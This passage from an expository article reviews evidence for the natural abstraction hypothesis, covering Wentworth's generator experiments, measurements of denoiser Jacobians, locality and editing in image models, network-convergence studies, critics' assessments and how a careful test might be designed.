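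The stand-in can mislead, because a generator may imitate its data badly. If it has learned to draw only upright digits, slant will not appear among the shared directions, however common it is in the data. Agreement between two generators reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, since networks trained in the same way may leave out the same things.

The agreement between the two generators could also have an explanation other than convergent concepts. If both imitate the same data well, they can produce roughly the same range of similar pictures near any given picture. Their degrees of freedom would then have to match approximately, whatever concepts they used. This is another form of the earlier objection about Hessians. The agreement is then evidence only that both generators had learned the data, which is a much weaker claim than the one a pragmascope needs.

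In another exchange in the comments on *The Pragmascope Idea*, a reader argued that the hypothesis guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the network, not that there is a convenient way to get it out. Wentworth thought the reader was basically right except about convenience, because his own argument for the exponential form suggested that the network would store the information in a relatively convenient format. He later withdrew that argument after finding that its proof was wrong, so it no longer answers the reader's doubt.

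### What came of it

In the progress report *The Plan* (2022), published on 1 December 2022, Wentworth wrote that calculating "local" natural abstractions in a generative image network had "worked quite well", but noted that he hadn't written up the experiment. A reader asked which abstractions he had been looking for and how he had calculated them, but his reply addressed other questions.

The same report says that Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade had both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their eight neighbours are on, and that this "basically did not work". The report doesn't explain why, but the method used on the generator would not carry over directly. A cell is either on or off, so it can't change slightly, and there is no Jacobian to calculate. Wentworth had also hoped to have efficient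 algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by the middle of that year, but he wrote that this hadn't happened.

He returned to image generators with Lorell in late 2023, after they had worked out the theory of natural latents. They spent three to four months trying to build an image editor on top of a standard image generation network. The editor was meant to find natural latents inside the network and let users change them, in the hope that these latents would match human concepts better than existing controls did. They deliberately tried the easiest and crudest approach at each step. It did not work very well, and they learned little from the failure, so they came to regard the project as a major mistake.

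That seems to contradict the good result from 2022, and at the end of 2024 a reader asked Wentworth whether the two were comparable. He replied that the earlier experiment had worked about as well as the more recent ones, but that he and Lorell had since adopted a much higher standard. They now wanted a change in a latent to do something like move one person's head, whereas in 2022 he had been satisfied if it moved anything in the picture in any natural way.

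This reply makes "basically correct" weaker support for the hypothesis. A direction that changes a digit in a natural-looking way may be a real feature of the pictures, but the derivation above requires a complete summary of what distant chunks share, and the direction may not be one. The editor's failure isn't strong evidence against the local version either, because an editor needs latents that each correspond to a single human concept. The local version only needs some set of directions that accounts for the shared information, even if those directions are mixtures that no user would recognise.

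In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth again described training several networks with different architectures and checking whether their representations converge. He called this work "much more wide open" than the study of physical systems, and reported no new results from image generators.

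## Published measurements on images and neural networks

Wentworth published no figures from his generator test, but other researchers have measured several closely related quantities in pictures and in the networks that produce them. They wanted to generate pictures, edit them or compare networks, not to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, so each study bears on only part of the hypothesis.

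### Fine detail in photographs of faces

The published work closest to a direct test of mediation concerns photographs of faces. In *Learning Multi-Scale Local Conditional Probability Models of Images*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) wanted to explain how networks can learn what pictures look like despite the enormous number of possible pictures. They proposed that, given a coarse version of a picture, the fine detail in one place depends only on what is around it.

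They used the Haar wavelet transform to separate coarse structure from fine detail. The transform replaces neighbouring pixel values with their averages and differences. For example, two pixels with brightness 10 and 14 become an average of 12 and a difference of 4, which are enough to recover the original values. One step turns a 160 by 160 pixel picture into an 80 by 80 coarse picture and three 80 by 80 layers of detail. A second step splits the coarse picture in the same way, reducing it to 40 by 40.

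If xⱼ is the coarse picture after j steps, dⱼ is the detail removed at step j and J is the number of steps, then

p(picture) = p(x_J) · p(d_J | x_J) · … · p(d₁ | x₁)

This is true of any set of pictures. The assumption to be tested is that a small window acts as a Markov blanket, meaning that each value in dⱼ is independent of all the detail outside the window, given the window's contents in both dⱼ and xⱼ.

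It's hard to check independence directly among thousands of variables, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested it through denoising. A denoising network receives a picture y, made by adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to a real picture, and learns to estimate the original with the smallest squared error. The best possible estimate is

x̂(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y)

where the gradient, called the score, points towards more probable noisy pictures. A network that denoises well has therefore learned about the probability distribution. The receptive field of a network is the part of the input that can affect a given output value. Kadkhodaie and colleagues proved that the detail has the Markov property for a set of windows if and only if a network whose receptive fields fit inside those windows can compute its score. If shrinking the receptive field does no harm, the detail further away wasn't contributing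 anything.

The networks were trained on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, with receptive fields for the detail ranging from 43 by 43 down to 5 by 5. The receptive field of the network for the 40 by 40 coarse picture always covered the whole picture. Shrinking the field for the detail to 9 by 9, about 1% of the finest layer, barely worsened denoising. Shrinking it to 5 by 5 made denoising worse only when there was little noise.

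Denoisers that worked directly on pixels did much worse as their receptive fields shrank, especially in heavy noise. In such noise, even the network with a 5 by 5 receptive field and access to the coarse picture beat a pixel network with a 43 by 43 receptive field. At the heaviest noise levels, that advantage came entirely from the coarse picture.

The same difference appeared when the networks generated new detail. Networks with 13 by 13 receptive fields started from a 40 by 40 pixel face, added detail up to 320 by 320 pixels, and produced natural-looking faces. A pixel network with a larger receptive field produced sharp details that didn't fit together across the face. A pixel network without a coarse face to start from produced a texture with pieces of face in it.

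This is good evidence for independence given a summary. Distant parts of a face do depend on each other, as the failure of the pixel networks shows, but the coarse picture accounts for nearly all of the dependence that matters for denoising. The evidence that the summary is small is weaker. The 9 by 9 windows contain 4 × 9 × 9 = 324 numbers, a figure Kadkhodaie and colleagues call "uncomfortably high", and the coarse picture contains another 1,600. The researchers chose averaging in advance rather than searching for the smallest summary that would work, so many of the 1,600 numbers may be unnecessary.

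The Markov property also allows distant details to depend on each other somewhat, because each window overlaps the next and information could pass along the chain. The telephone theorem describes such chains, and most of the information would probably be lost, but the experiment doesn't measure how much arrives. None of the networks used the whole finest layer, which is 80 by 80.

Average squared error can also hide a dependence that involves only a few pixels. For example, when a person wears matching earrings, the pattern on one predicts the pattern on the other, which is well outside a 9 by 9 window. A network that ignored the match would lose very little accuracy on average. A 40 by 40 picture may also be too coarse to show either pattern.

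Cropped and centred photographs of faces are also unusually uniform. Kadkhodaie and colleagues expected that a more varied collection would need a much larger network for the coarse picture. They left open how to reduce the number of dimensions further.

### Whether locality comes from the data

Kadkhodaie and colleagues forced their networks to be local, but the networks in diffusion models often become local without that constraint. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. To estimate a pixel, their networks rely mostly on the noisy pixels near it. A leading explanation was that this locality comes from the architecture, because convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over a picture.

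Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that these models rely mostly on nearby pixels to estimate each pixel because of the statistics of the images. They compared deep denoisers with the best possible linear denoiser, which estimates each pixel as a weighted sum of the noisy ones. The linear denoiser has no convolutional filters or other built-in preference for nearby pixels, but it showed similar locality. They traced this, in theory and in experiments, to the correlations between pixels in natural images.

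The linear case is simple enough to work through. If the pixels have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the best linear denoiser is

x̂ = Σ (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ y

so the weights depend only on the noise level and the data. Take a row of three pixels, each with variance 1, where neighbours have a correlation of 0.9 and the two ends have a correlation of 0.81. To estimate the first pixel, the formula gives these weights:

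| Noise variance | Weight on the first pixel | Weight on the second | Weight on the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The third pixel is strongly correlated with the first, but in light noise it gets almost no weight because the nearer pixels already provide the same information. In heavy noise the nearer pixels are less reliable, so the weight spreads to more distant ones. This fits the finding that small receptive fields hurt pixel networks most in heavy noise.

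Lukoianov and colleagues also used these statistics to build a denoiser from a formula, without training a deep network. This denoiser matched the output of deep diffusion models better than an earlier formula that experts designed around the properties of convolutional networks.

This work is relevant to the hypothesis because it traces locality to the images, and a pattern that came only from the architecture would be no evidence for abstractability. But locality only suggests that a pixel's neighbourhood is a Markov blanket, not that a few variables summarise that neighbourhood. The linear comparison also uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which miss the more complicated relationships between objects in a photograph. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) applies the idea of phases from physics to datasets to look for a more general explanation.

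### How many directions a denoiser responds to

The Jacobian of the best possible denoiser has a second meaning, which one can derive from the formula for x̂(y) above:

∂x̂ᵢ/∂yⱼ = Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ | y) / σ²

The right-hand side is the covariance between the true values of pixels i and j given the noisy picture. In the three-pixel example with noise variance 0.1, this covariance is 0.1 × 0.06, or 0.006, for the first and third pixels. If the Jacobian has low rank, a few patterns account for all the remaining uncertainty about the picture, including any covariance between distant parts.

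Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured that rank in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* to develop better editing tools. They tested four diffusion models, each trained on a different collection of images, at noise levels from t = 0 (a clean picture) to t = 1 (pure noise). They defined the rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to just over 98% of the total for all the singular values, and averaged it over 15 random starting points.

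In all four models, the rank was below 10% of the number of dimensions for t between 0.2 and 0.7, and close to 100% at the smallest and largest values of t. Ten percent is about 307 directions for the smallest images, which have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, and about 1,229 for images of 64 × 64 pixels. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024), a related paper, also found low-rank Jacobians at certain noise levels.

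The rank is high near t = 0 because a denoiser given an almost clean picture mostly copies it, and copying uses every direction. Near t = 1, the picture has almost no effect on the estimate, so small errors in the network may make up a large share of that small effect, and errors can point in any direction.

Chen and colleagues' models provide better evidence about the number of variables than Wentworth's generator, whose designer chose the size of its latent vector. Two of the models work directly on pixels, so their input has as many dimensions as their output and nothing forces the rank to be low. The other two compress the picture first, which may account for some of their result.

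Chen and colleagues also give a supporting theorem. If the pictures lie in a limited number of low-dimensional spaces at right angles to each other, the rank can be no higher than the sum of those spaces' dimensions. But this condition assumes much of what would have to be shown to establish abstractability.

A whole picture has a few hundred directions, so any two patches can share at most about that many, and the true number may be far lower. This limit is only approximate because the definition of rank ignores up to 2% of the total squared strength. Most of that total probably comes from neighbouring pixels, so most of the much weaker covariance between distant patches could be in the ignored part.

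Interpreting the Jacobian as a covariance also depends on the network being close to the ideal denoiser. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so checking whether the Jacobian is symmetric partly tests this. In the model trained on the smallest pictures, Chen and colleagues found that the Jacobian was nearly symmetric for t below 0.1 and between 0.6 and 0.7. The rank is also low in the second range, so the covariance interpretation is safest there.

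Chen and colleagues also found that the linear approximation held over large changes. At about t = 0.7, it predicted the network's output after a step of length 40, while pure noise in the smallest pictures has a length of about 55. This would matter for the local version of the hypothesis, which covers only small changes. But they compared the predicted picture with the actual picture, and the test should compare the predicted change with the actual change. If a step changes the picture only slightly, the two pictures will look alike even if the predicted change is wrong.

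### Editing one region and watching the rest

Another part of the local version is that different patches respond to different directions, apart from the ones they share. Image editing depends on this, because an edit that closes a person's eyes shouldn't move their hair.

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators are trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They used the rows of the generator's Jacobian for one region of the picture to find the directions in latent space that change that region most. Then they removed the components of those directions that would also change the rest of the picture.

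They expected the Jacobian to have low rank, but numerically it had full rank. They attributed this to noise introduced by the generator, and wrote M = JᵀJ as the sum of a low-rank matrix L and a matrix S with few non-zero entries. They found the two parts by minimising

‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

where the first term adds up the singular values of L and the second adds up the sizes of the entries in S. The answer depends on λ. Zhu and colleagues tried several values and picked 1/60 because the edits looked best, and they didn't report the ranks that resulted. Their work therefore provides no count of variables.

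Without the division into L and S, the method failed. When it kept only directions that had almost no effect on the rest of the picture, those directions could not edit the target region either. So the generator has no direction that moves the eyes and leaves everything else exactly still. The separation described by the local version of the hypothesis is only approximate in these networks.

The approximate separation reduced unwanted changes but did not eliminate them. Zhu and colleagues measured the mean squared change outside the edited area. Removing the unwanted directions reduced this change from 0.0014 to 0.00099 (about 29%) when an edit closed a person's eyes, and from 0.00063 to 0.00020 (about 68%) when an edit closed the mouth. Some of the reduction may have occurred because the edits themselves became weaker. In a separate test, the mouth opened only slightly under the strictest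 setting, and opened further when they allowed more change elsewhere.

The method couldn't open a mouth naturally, because that requires the chin to move too. It also tended to close both eyes together and could rarely close just one. The eyes are not adjacent, so this is a clear case of distant patches responding to a shared direction, presumably because few people in photographs are winking. Real eyes can close independently, so the generator is an imperfect model of real faces in this respect.

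The directions also worked on pictures other than the ones in which Zhu and colleagues found them. They took the direction for closing the eyes from a single face and applied it to 10,000 others, and the eyes closed in around 90% of them. This result suggests that many pictures share at least some summary variables, which matters because the hypothesis would be much less interesting if every picture needed its own.

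Chen and colleagues built a similar editor for diffusion models. They selected one of the five directions to which a region responded most, v, and removed its overlap with the five directions to which the rest of the picture responded most:

v_p = (I − V̄V̄ᵀ) v

This is the same projection as in the condition for the local version, except that the columns of V̄ are the strongest directions for everything outside the region, whether or not the region shares them. Human evaluators judged that 80% of the edits changed the target and left unrelated areas alone, compared with 55% for the best of five other methods. Edits were less local when Chen and colleagues skipped the projection, and removing only five directions was enough for good results.

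That is encouraging for the claim that a region and its surroundings strongly share only a few directions, since the full Jacobian has hundreds. But each edit followed only one direction, and a region may have many others that affect its surroundings. On a standard measure of similarity between the edited and original pictures, where 1 means identical, the editor scored 0.71, while the method that evaluators ranked second scored 0.94. The measure includes the region that was meant to change, so it doesn't isolate damage to the rest of the picture.

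Other methods are built around the same distinction. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) looks for directions that change one region substantially while keeping the rest nearly fixed, however the image is divided. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) comes even closer to the local version. It splits the Jacobian of each of several regions into a joint component, shared by the regions, and an individual component.

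Editing can succeed with only one good direction, so successful edits are weaker evidence than a measurement of mediation would be. The joint components would be a natural place to start measuring mediation.

### Agreement between networks

Studies of whether different learners find the same variables usually compare how two networks arrange the same set of items. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They surveyed earlier examples and added a comparison of vision models with language models. The distances between items were more similar across the two kinds of model when the models were larger.

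*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes two models as aligned if they place the same items close together. One way to score this is to list each item's nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours per list, two unrelated networks would agree on about 1% of the neighbours by chance.

Work from 2026 has questioned both the measurements in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and their interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between better performance and greater similarity has appeared only with the nearest-neighbour score, which ignores the large-scale arrangement of the representations. Two networks would get a high score if both grouped dogs with dogs and lorries with lorries, even if one placed dogs closer to cats and the other placed them closer to lorries.

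Gröger and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which discusses their work, says that some of the apparent alignment may come from random or spurious correlations, which can arise more easily as networks grow.

If larger networks have more features and the number of pictures stays the same, measures that fit one network's features to another's can show similarity rising with size even when the networks are not converging. Suppose an experimenter uses ordinary linear regression to predict an unrelated quantity across 1,000 pictures. With 900 random features, the regression will on average explain 900/999, or about 90%, of the quantity's variation. With 50 features, it will explain about 5%. The experimenter can guard against this effect by shuffling the pictures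 for one network and checking how much similarity remains, or by testing the fit on new pictures.

Philosophers have a further objection, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* calls the disjunction problem. If something inside a network responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, correlation alone can't establish whether it represents "horse" or "horse, or cow in the dark". Two networks could share exactly the same category of this second kind. The paper suggests looking at how networks use their representations in tasks, as well as what those representations correlate with.

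It's also unclear what the networks are supposed to converge to. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence to the same representation up to some transformation, so its strength depends on which transformations are allowed. Moving, rotating and rescaling a representation preserves its pattern of nearest neighbours, but an arbitrary reversible relabelling can destroy it. The theorems about natural latents identify variables only up to such relabellings, so two networks could have latents that are equivalent under the theorems and still fail the nearest-neighbour test.

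*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks are aligned but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the shared target in terms of the probability distribution over events in the world, and the objection is that a distribution is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. A more concrete part of their proposal is that the ideal representation reproduces the pointwise mutual information between events:

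PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If two events each occur in 10% of scenes and occur together in 5%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(0.05/0.01), or about 2.3 bits. Averaging PMI over all combinations of two variables' values gives their mutual information, so PMI is related to abstractability. But a complete table of PMI values shows which events tend to occur together, without showing whether a few variables explain why. Reproducing the table could require a representation with almost as many dimensions as there are events.

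### Shared human-made data

Even if the measurements are right, the networks may agree because people made their training data. People decide what to photograph, put it in the middle of the frame and describe it in a caption. The caption for a photo of a dog on a wooden floor usually mentions the dog and leaves out the grain of the floorboards. A vision model and a language model that both learn to represent dogs may therefore have learned what people find worth recording.

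The editing studies show signs of these choices. Chen and colleagues found that their editing directions tended to lie near the middle of the picture, and explained that the objects in their collections are usually there. The directions therefore partly reflect where photographers point their cameras.

The choice of test data can have the same effect. If every test picture shows one well-lit object, networks that represent objects similarly but differ in everything else will look very similar. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* lists the influence of the test data as an unsolved puzzle.

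This objection doesn't refute convergence. People may choose what to photograph because those things are natural summaries of their surroundings, in which case the shared data would be one way the world shapes both networks. But the existing comparisons can't distinguish this from agreement that comes from human habits. Training the networks on separate collections wouldn't help much if people had selected both. A better test would use data that nobody selected or described, such as recordings from fixed cameras and other sensors, and check whether the networks still agreed. That would be a much more direct test of the claim that many kinds of mind, including those that don't learn from us, learn the same abstractions.

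### Why agreement and mediation are different

Two networks can agree without having found a small summary. If each one stored every pixel, the distances between pictures would be identical in both, and they would score perfectly on any of these measures, even though each representation would be as large as the picture. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether a few variables mediate between distant parts.

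Two networks can also have good mediators that contain different information. For example, the coin whose bias is either 0.3 or 0.7 might be flipped in two batches of 100. One network infers the bias almost perfectly from the first batch and stores only that, while the other stores the whole first batch. The second batch is very nearly independent of the first given the inferred bias, and exactly independent given the whole first batch.

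We can give both networks 1,000 examples, half from each kind of coin, and list each example's ten nearest neighbours in each network. The first network puts about 500 examples at the same point, so its ten neighbours are an arbitrary choice from those. In the second, the neighbours tend to be examples whose individual flips happen to match. The two lists will share only about 2% of their entries, which is hardly better than chance. The theorem about mediators guarantees that the stored batch determines the bias, but a nearest-neighbour score can't detect that relationship.

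## How critics and the author have judged the evidence

In April 2021, Wentworth announced a project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis directly. He sounded optimistic about running experiments soon, both then and in September and December. In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out in *Natural Abstractions* that almost two years had passed without a major empirical test, although testing was the original reason for developing the theory. They found this worrying because Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim.

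### Plans and results

The table compares what Wentworth planned in 2021 with what he had done by early 2024.

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulate a realistic system in detail and count the variables that matter far away | He counted them in random linear networks |
| Have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022 | He didn't have them, and the attempts on the Game of Life failed |
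| Check whether different trained networks learn the same abstractions | The test on a digit classifier failed, and he reported rough agreement between two image generators without giving figures |
| Check whether those abstractions match human concepts | He and Lorell built an image editor that relied on such a match, and it did not work very well |

The complaint was accurate, because only the linear networks came with published figures, and they are artificial systems. Wentworth was open about his failures, so there is little reason to suspect he mentioned only what worked. But the failures aren't clear evidence against the hypothesis, because the method may have been at fault in each case.

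Wentworth replied that he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was easy to show to others. For the details he was still working out, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. He ran experiments when they helped him find the right answers, and was not trying to build a case that would stand up to every objection. He thought academic incentives push researchers to spend too much effort on building such a case.

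He has a point about the details. For example, a larger and more careful version of the classifier test would still have measured the wrong thing. One of the three reviewers agreed with him about academia, but warned of the opposite failure, in which people think about important problems for years without producing a usable result.

The reply explains how Wentworth spent his time, but it gives other people no reason to share his confidence. His private judgment had also been wrong before. He called abstractability "basically proven" in 2022 and later took it back. An experimenter who is unsure of the right definition can also try several. If three definitions of a summary all give a handful of variables for the same system, the choice between them matters little. If they give 5, 50 and 5,000, the experimenter has learned which details need more work.

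The reviewers also thought that interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, was already making progress on universality without Wentworth's theory. The evidence they listed in *Natural Abstractions* is mixed. Separately trained image classifiers often develop similar circuits and learn to classify pictures in a similar order. But different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently, and small networks trained on a mathematical task learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and data order.

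Wentworth answered that interpretability had worked mainly on small, simple circuits, such as those that detect edges, and that its methods failed in the later layers of image networks. The reviewer who replied agreed. A later reader objected that researchers studying language models had at least found concepts such as truth-telling and Arabic in real systems, while Wentworth's results were about random variables and causal diagrams. The reader wanted some sign that his methods could identify the abstractions in a model like GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model.

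Wentworth still planned to put theory first. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he hoped to clear up the basic confusions about agency and abstraction, then use the results to build reliable interpretability methods. According to *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, a dialogue from October 2023, he had also applied for a grant to do more research and perhaps release products that would test his hypotheses sooner. The image editor was one such product. Users judge a product honestly, but it can fail because the interface is clumsy or the underlying network is poor, so it is a weak test of the hypothesis.

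### An experiment the critics proposed

Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched an experiment of their own in an appendix. It uses the MNIST digits and begins by training a model that gives the probability of any picture X. A second network then computes a summary Λ(X), and training makes the summary as small as possible while keeping the pixels independent given Λ:

minimise H(Λ(X)) while I(Xᵢ; all other pixels | Λ(X)) ≈ 0 for every pixel i

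Training starts with Λ as a complete copy of the picture, which satisfies the condition but is far too large. The optimistic prediction is that Λ will shrink until it contains only the value of the digit and something about the handwriting style. If every picture is a seven, Λ should contain only the style. In a companion experiment, the experimenter repeatedly redraws the pixels one at a time and checks whether the same information survives.

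The reviewers offered the idea only as a starting point for others, and they saw several problems with it. The 784 pixels give 784 conditions, and mutual information is hard to optimise. The probability model will be wrong about some strange pictures. Λ could also contain exactly the right information in a form that nobody can read.

A further problem is that the experiment requires pixels to be independent given Λ however close together they are. Suppose a picture has 100 places where the edge of a pen stroke could fall slightly to one side or the other, and each edge position affects two neighbouring pixels. Λ then has to record 100 bits to make the neighbours independent, even if none of those bits matters anywhere else in the picture. Naming the digit takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A large Λ would therefore count against abstractability only if the experimenter required independence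 just between pixels that are far apart.

Wentworth wrote that he loved the reviewers' ideas. He added that he had run similar checks on MNIST networks the previous summer, but had looked at information at a distance.

### Soares and later verdicts

Later in March 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published a more informal review. He had studied Wentworth's work the year before and had questioned him throughout a journey of about 36 hours. Soares had once pursued the same goal and thought Wentworth had good intuitions, but he found the technical ideas oversold.

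Soares concentrated on two results about natural abstractions. The first was a version of the resampling theorem, which turned out to apply only to systems with infinitely many variables. Soares built an example in which ever larger finite systems did not approach the answer for the infinite one. He had hoped to learn about everyday concepts such as windows, and objected, "There are only finitely many windows!" The second was the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which assumes that a small summary exists. Soares wanted to know when and why it would. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he hadn't been paying enough attention to it.

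Soares was exasperated by the gap between Wentworth's theorems and his descriptions of them in English. Another reader, who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, did not feel misled because Wentworth had always described the mathematics as tentative, but this reader allowed that someone who knew only the published posts might feel differently. Wentworth replied that Soares had caught him at about the peak of his confidence, but doubted that this fully explained why the two had different impressions.

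Soares assessed the theorems, not the experiments, but he made a guess that experiments could check. He expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind used would depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals. That would count against convergence. It would also count against abstractability if many of those abstractions described the same object, because the object's summary would no longer be small.

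In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gave perhaps a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, was basically right about the issue behind most of their disagreements. That issue is mainly whether AI systems will share our concepts. A commenter elsewhere connected it to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Yudkowsky seemed to reject in one place and partly accept in another. Wentworth's estimate expresses his belief and does not come from an experiment.

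Over the winter of 2024–25, one of the March 2023 critique's three authors reassessed it in the annual review of posts on LessWrong, the forum that hosts most of this discussion. He stood by the criticisms, still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic than my views", and regretted not making that disagreement clearer. He also had the impression that people were discussing natural abstractions less. He guessed that this was because Wentworth was writing less about them and other kinds of safety research had become more exciting, but he couldn't rule out that many people had quietly grown more pessimistic.

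### What would count against the hypothesis

A reader of Wentworth's 2021 announcement asked what success or failure of the tests would look like. *Abstractions are not Natural* raised the question again in November 2024. Its author believed that two systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike.

The post's main example is a game on a 6-by-6 board of squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. Player A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could have a separate rule for each square in each colour, or 72 rules. A program that has to be short would group the squares into "top half" and "bottom half" and need only four rules. Player B scores for white squares around the rim and black ones in the middle, so a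 short program for B would group the squares into "rim" and "middle".

The two players see the same board but form different abstractions. A defender of the hypothesis can attribute this to different goals, and can excuse other failures by citing different senses, surroundings or memory limits. The author worried that, with enough of these excuses, the hypothesis would amount to little more than the claim that identical systems learn identical abstractions.

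One commenter who defended the hypothesis said that systems must share an environment to converge on the same abstractions, but needn't share goals or constraints. A failure to converge when goals and constraints differ would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. The commenter argued that different senses only slow convergence. People can't see radio waves or infrared, but found both concepts useful once they became more capable. The commenter added that the systems' goals must reward fairly general abilities and that the systems must acquire those abilities. Weaker systems might learn only some of the natural abstractions.

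This is a real prediction, but a defender could excuse almost any failure to converge by concluding that one of the systems wasn't capable enough. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to measure capability separately, for example by how well each system does on tasks that are new to it, and set the required score before comparing the systems' abstractions.

The board game is less of a problem for abstractability. If each square starts out black or white at random, distant squares contain no information about each other, so the correct summary is empty. Another commenter pointed out that "top half" and "rim" can be seen as part of the scoring rules rather than the board.

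Suppose the board is finished and either A or B has played perfectly, with equal probability. Eighteen of the 36 squares end up the same colour either way, and we can identify the player from any one of the other 18. The left and right halves of the board then share exactly one bit, the identity of the player, and are independent once we know it. That bit is an exact natural latent, although neither player needs it to win.

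The author also suggested that defenders could make a weaker claim, that the world has an objective set of abstractions whether or not most minds use them. This roughly amounts to accepting abstractability but not convergence.

No single failure can refute abstractability, because it is a claim about "most" physical systems. One could test 20 systems chosen at random. If 15 or more had small summaries, that would be good evidence for "most", since it would happen only about 2% of the time if the true share were half. But nobody has said what the 20 systems should be drawn from, and a researcher who chooses them by hand will tend to choose gases, gears and other systems that people already know how to summarise.

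### What a careful test would fix in advance

The local version avoids part of this problem because an experimenter can test it on one network at a time. Before computing anything, the experimenter should write down what would count as failure. Suppose the test uses a generator trained on street photographs, with a latent vector of 100 numbers.

The experimenter would have to choose the parts of the picture before the test, perhaps as a regular grid of patches, because anyone who could redraw them afterwards could keep trying until some arrangement passed. One philosophical critic has argued that even the standard derivation of thermodynamics from the motion of molecules depends on an observer's choice of which molecular states to group together. The pixel grid makes the choice less arbitrary in a picture, but the size of the patches still matters. Each pair of patches should also share a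 reasonable amount of information, say at least one bit. Otherwise the pair passes automatically because there is nothing to explain.

The experimenter should set a minimum distance between patches, in pixels, and repeat the measurement at several larger distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested looking for plateaus, where the shared information stops falling for a while. A short plateau is not evidence, because one can appear even when the information falls steadily. For example, if two patches share three bits and the experimenter moves them apart in 30 steps, at least one step must reduce the shared information by 0.1 bits or less, assuming it never rises. The prediction must therefore include a minimum plateau length.

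The next quantity is the number of shared directions, for example three out of the 100. The same three directions should work for many distant patches, as Wentworth checked for two destinations in his linear network. The experimenter can test this by choosing the directions using half of the distant patches and testing them on the other half.

The limit on leftover dependence should be a total over all the remaining directions, measured in bits at a stated noise level. Suppose that after removing three directions, the two patches still have a correlation of 0.1 along each of the other 97. Each correlation amounts to only 0.007 bits, but together they come to 0.70 bits, nearly as much as two variables share when their correlation is 0.8. A rule that ignored every correlation below 0.2 would miss all 0.70 bits.

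Finally, the experimenter needs a comparison system that should fail the test. An untrained generator would be useful, but nobody knows beforehand whether it would fail. A better choice is a second generator trained on the same photographs, with the right half of each replaced by a mirror image of the left. If a patch on the left can change in 20 independent ways, its reflection changes in the same 20 ways, so no three directions will make the patch and its reflection independent. If the mirrored generator passes, the test can't detect a failure, and a pass by the ordinary generator isn't evidence for the hypothesis.
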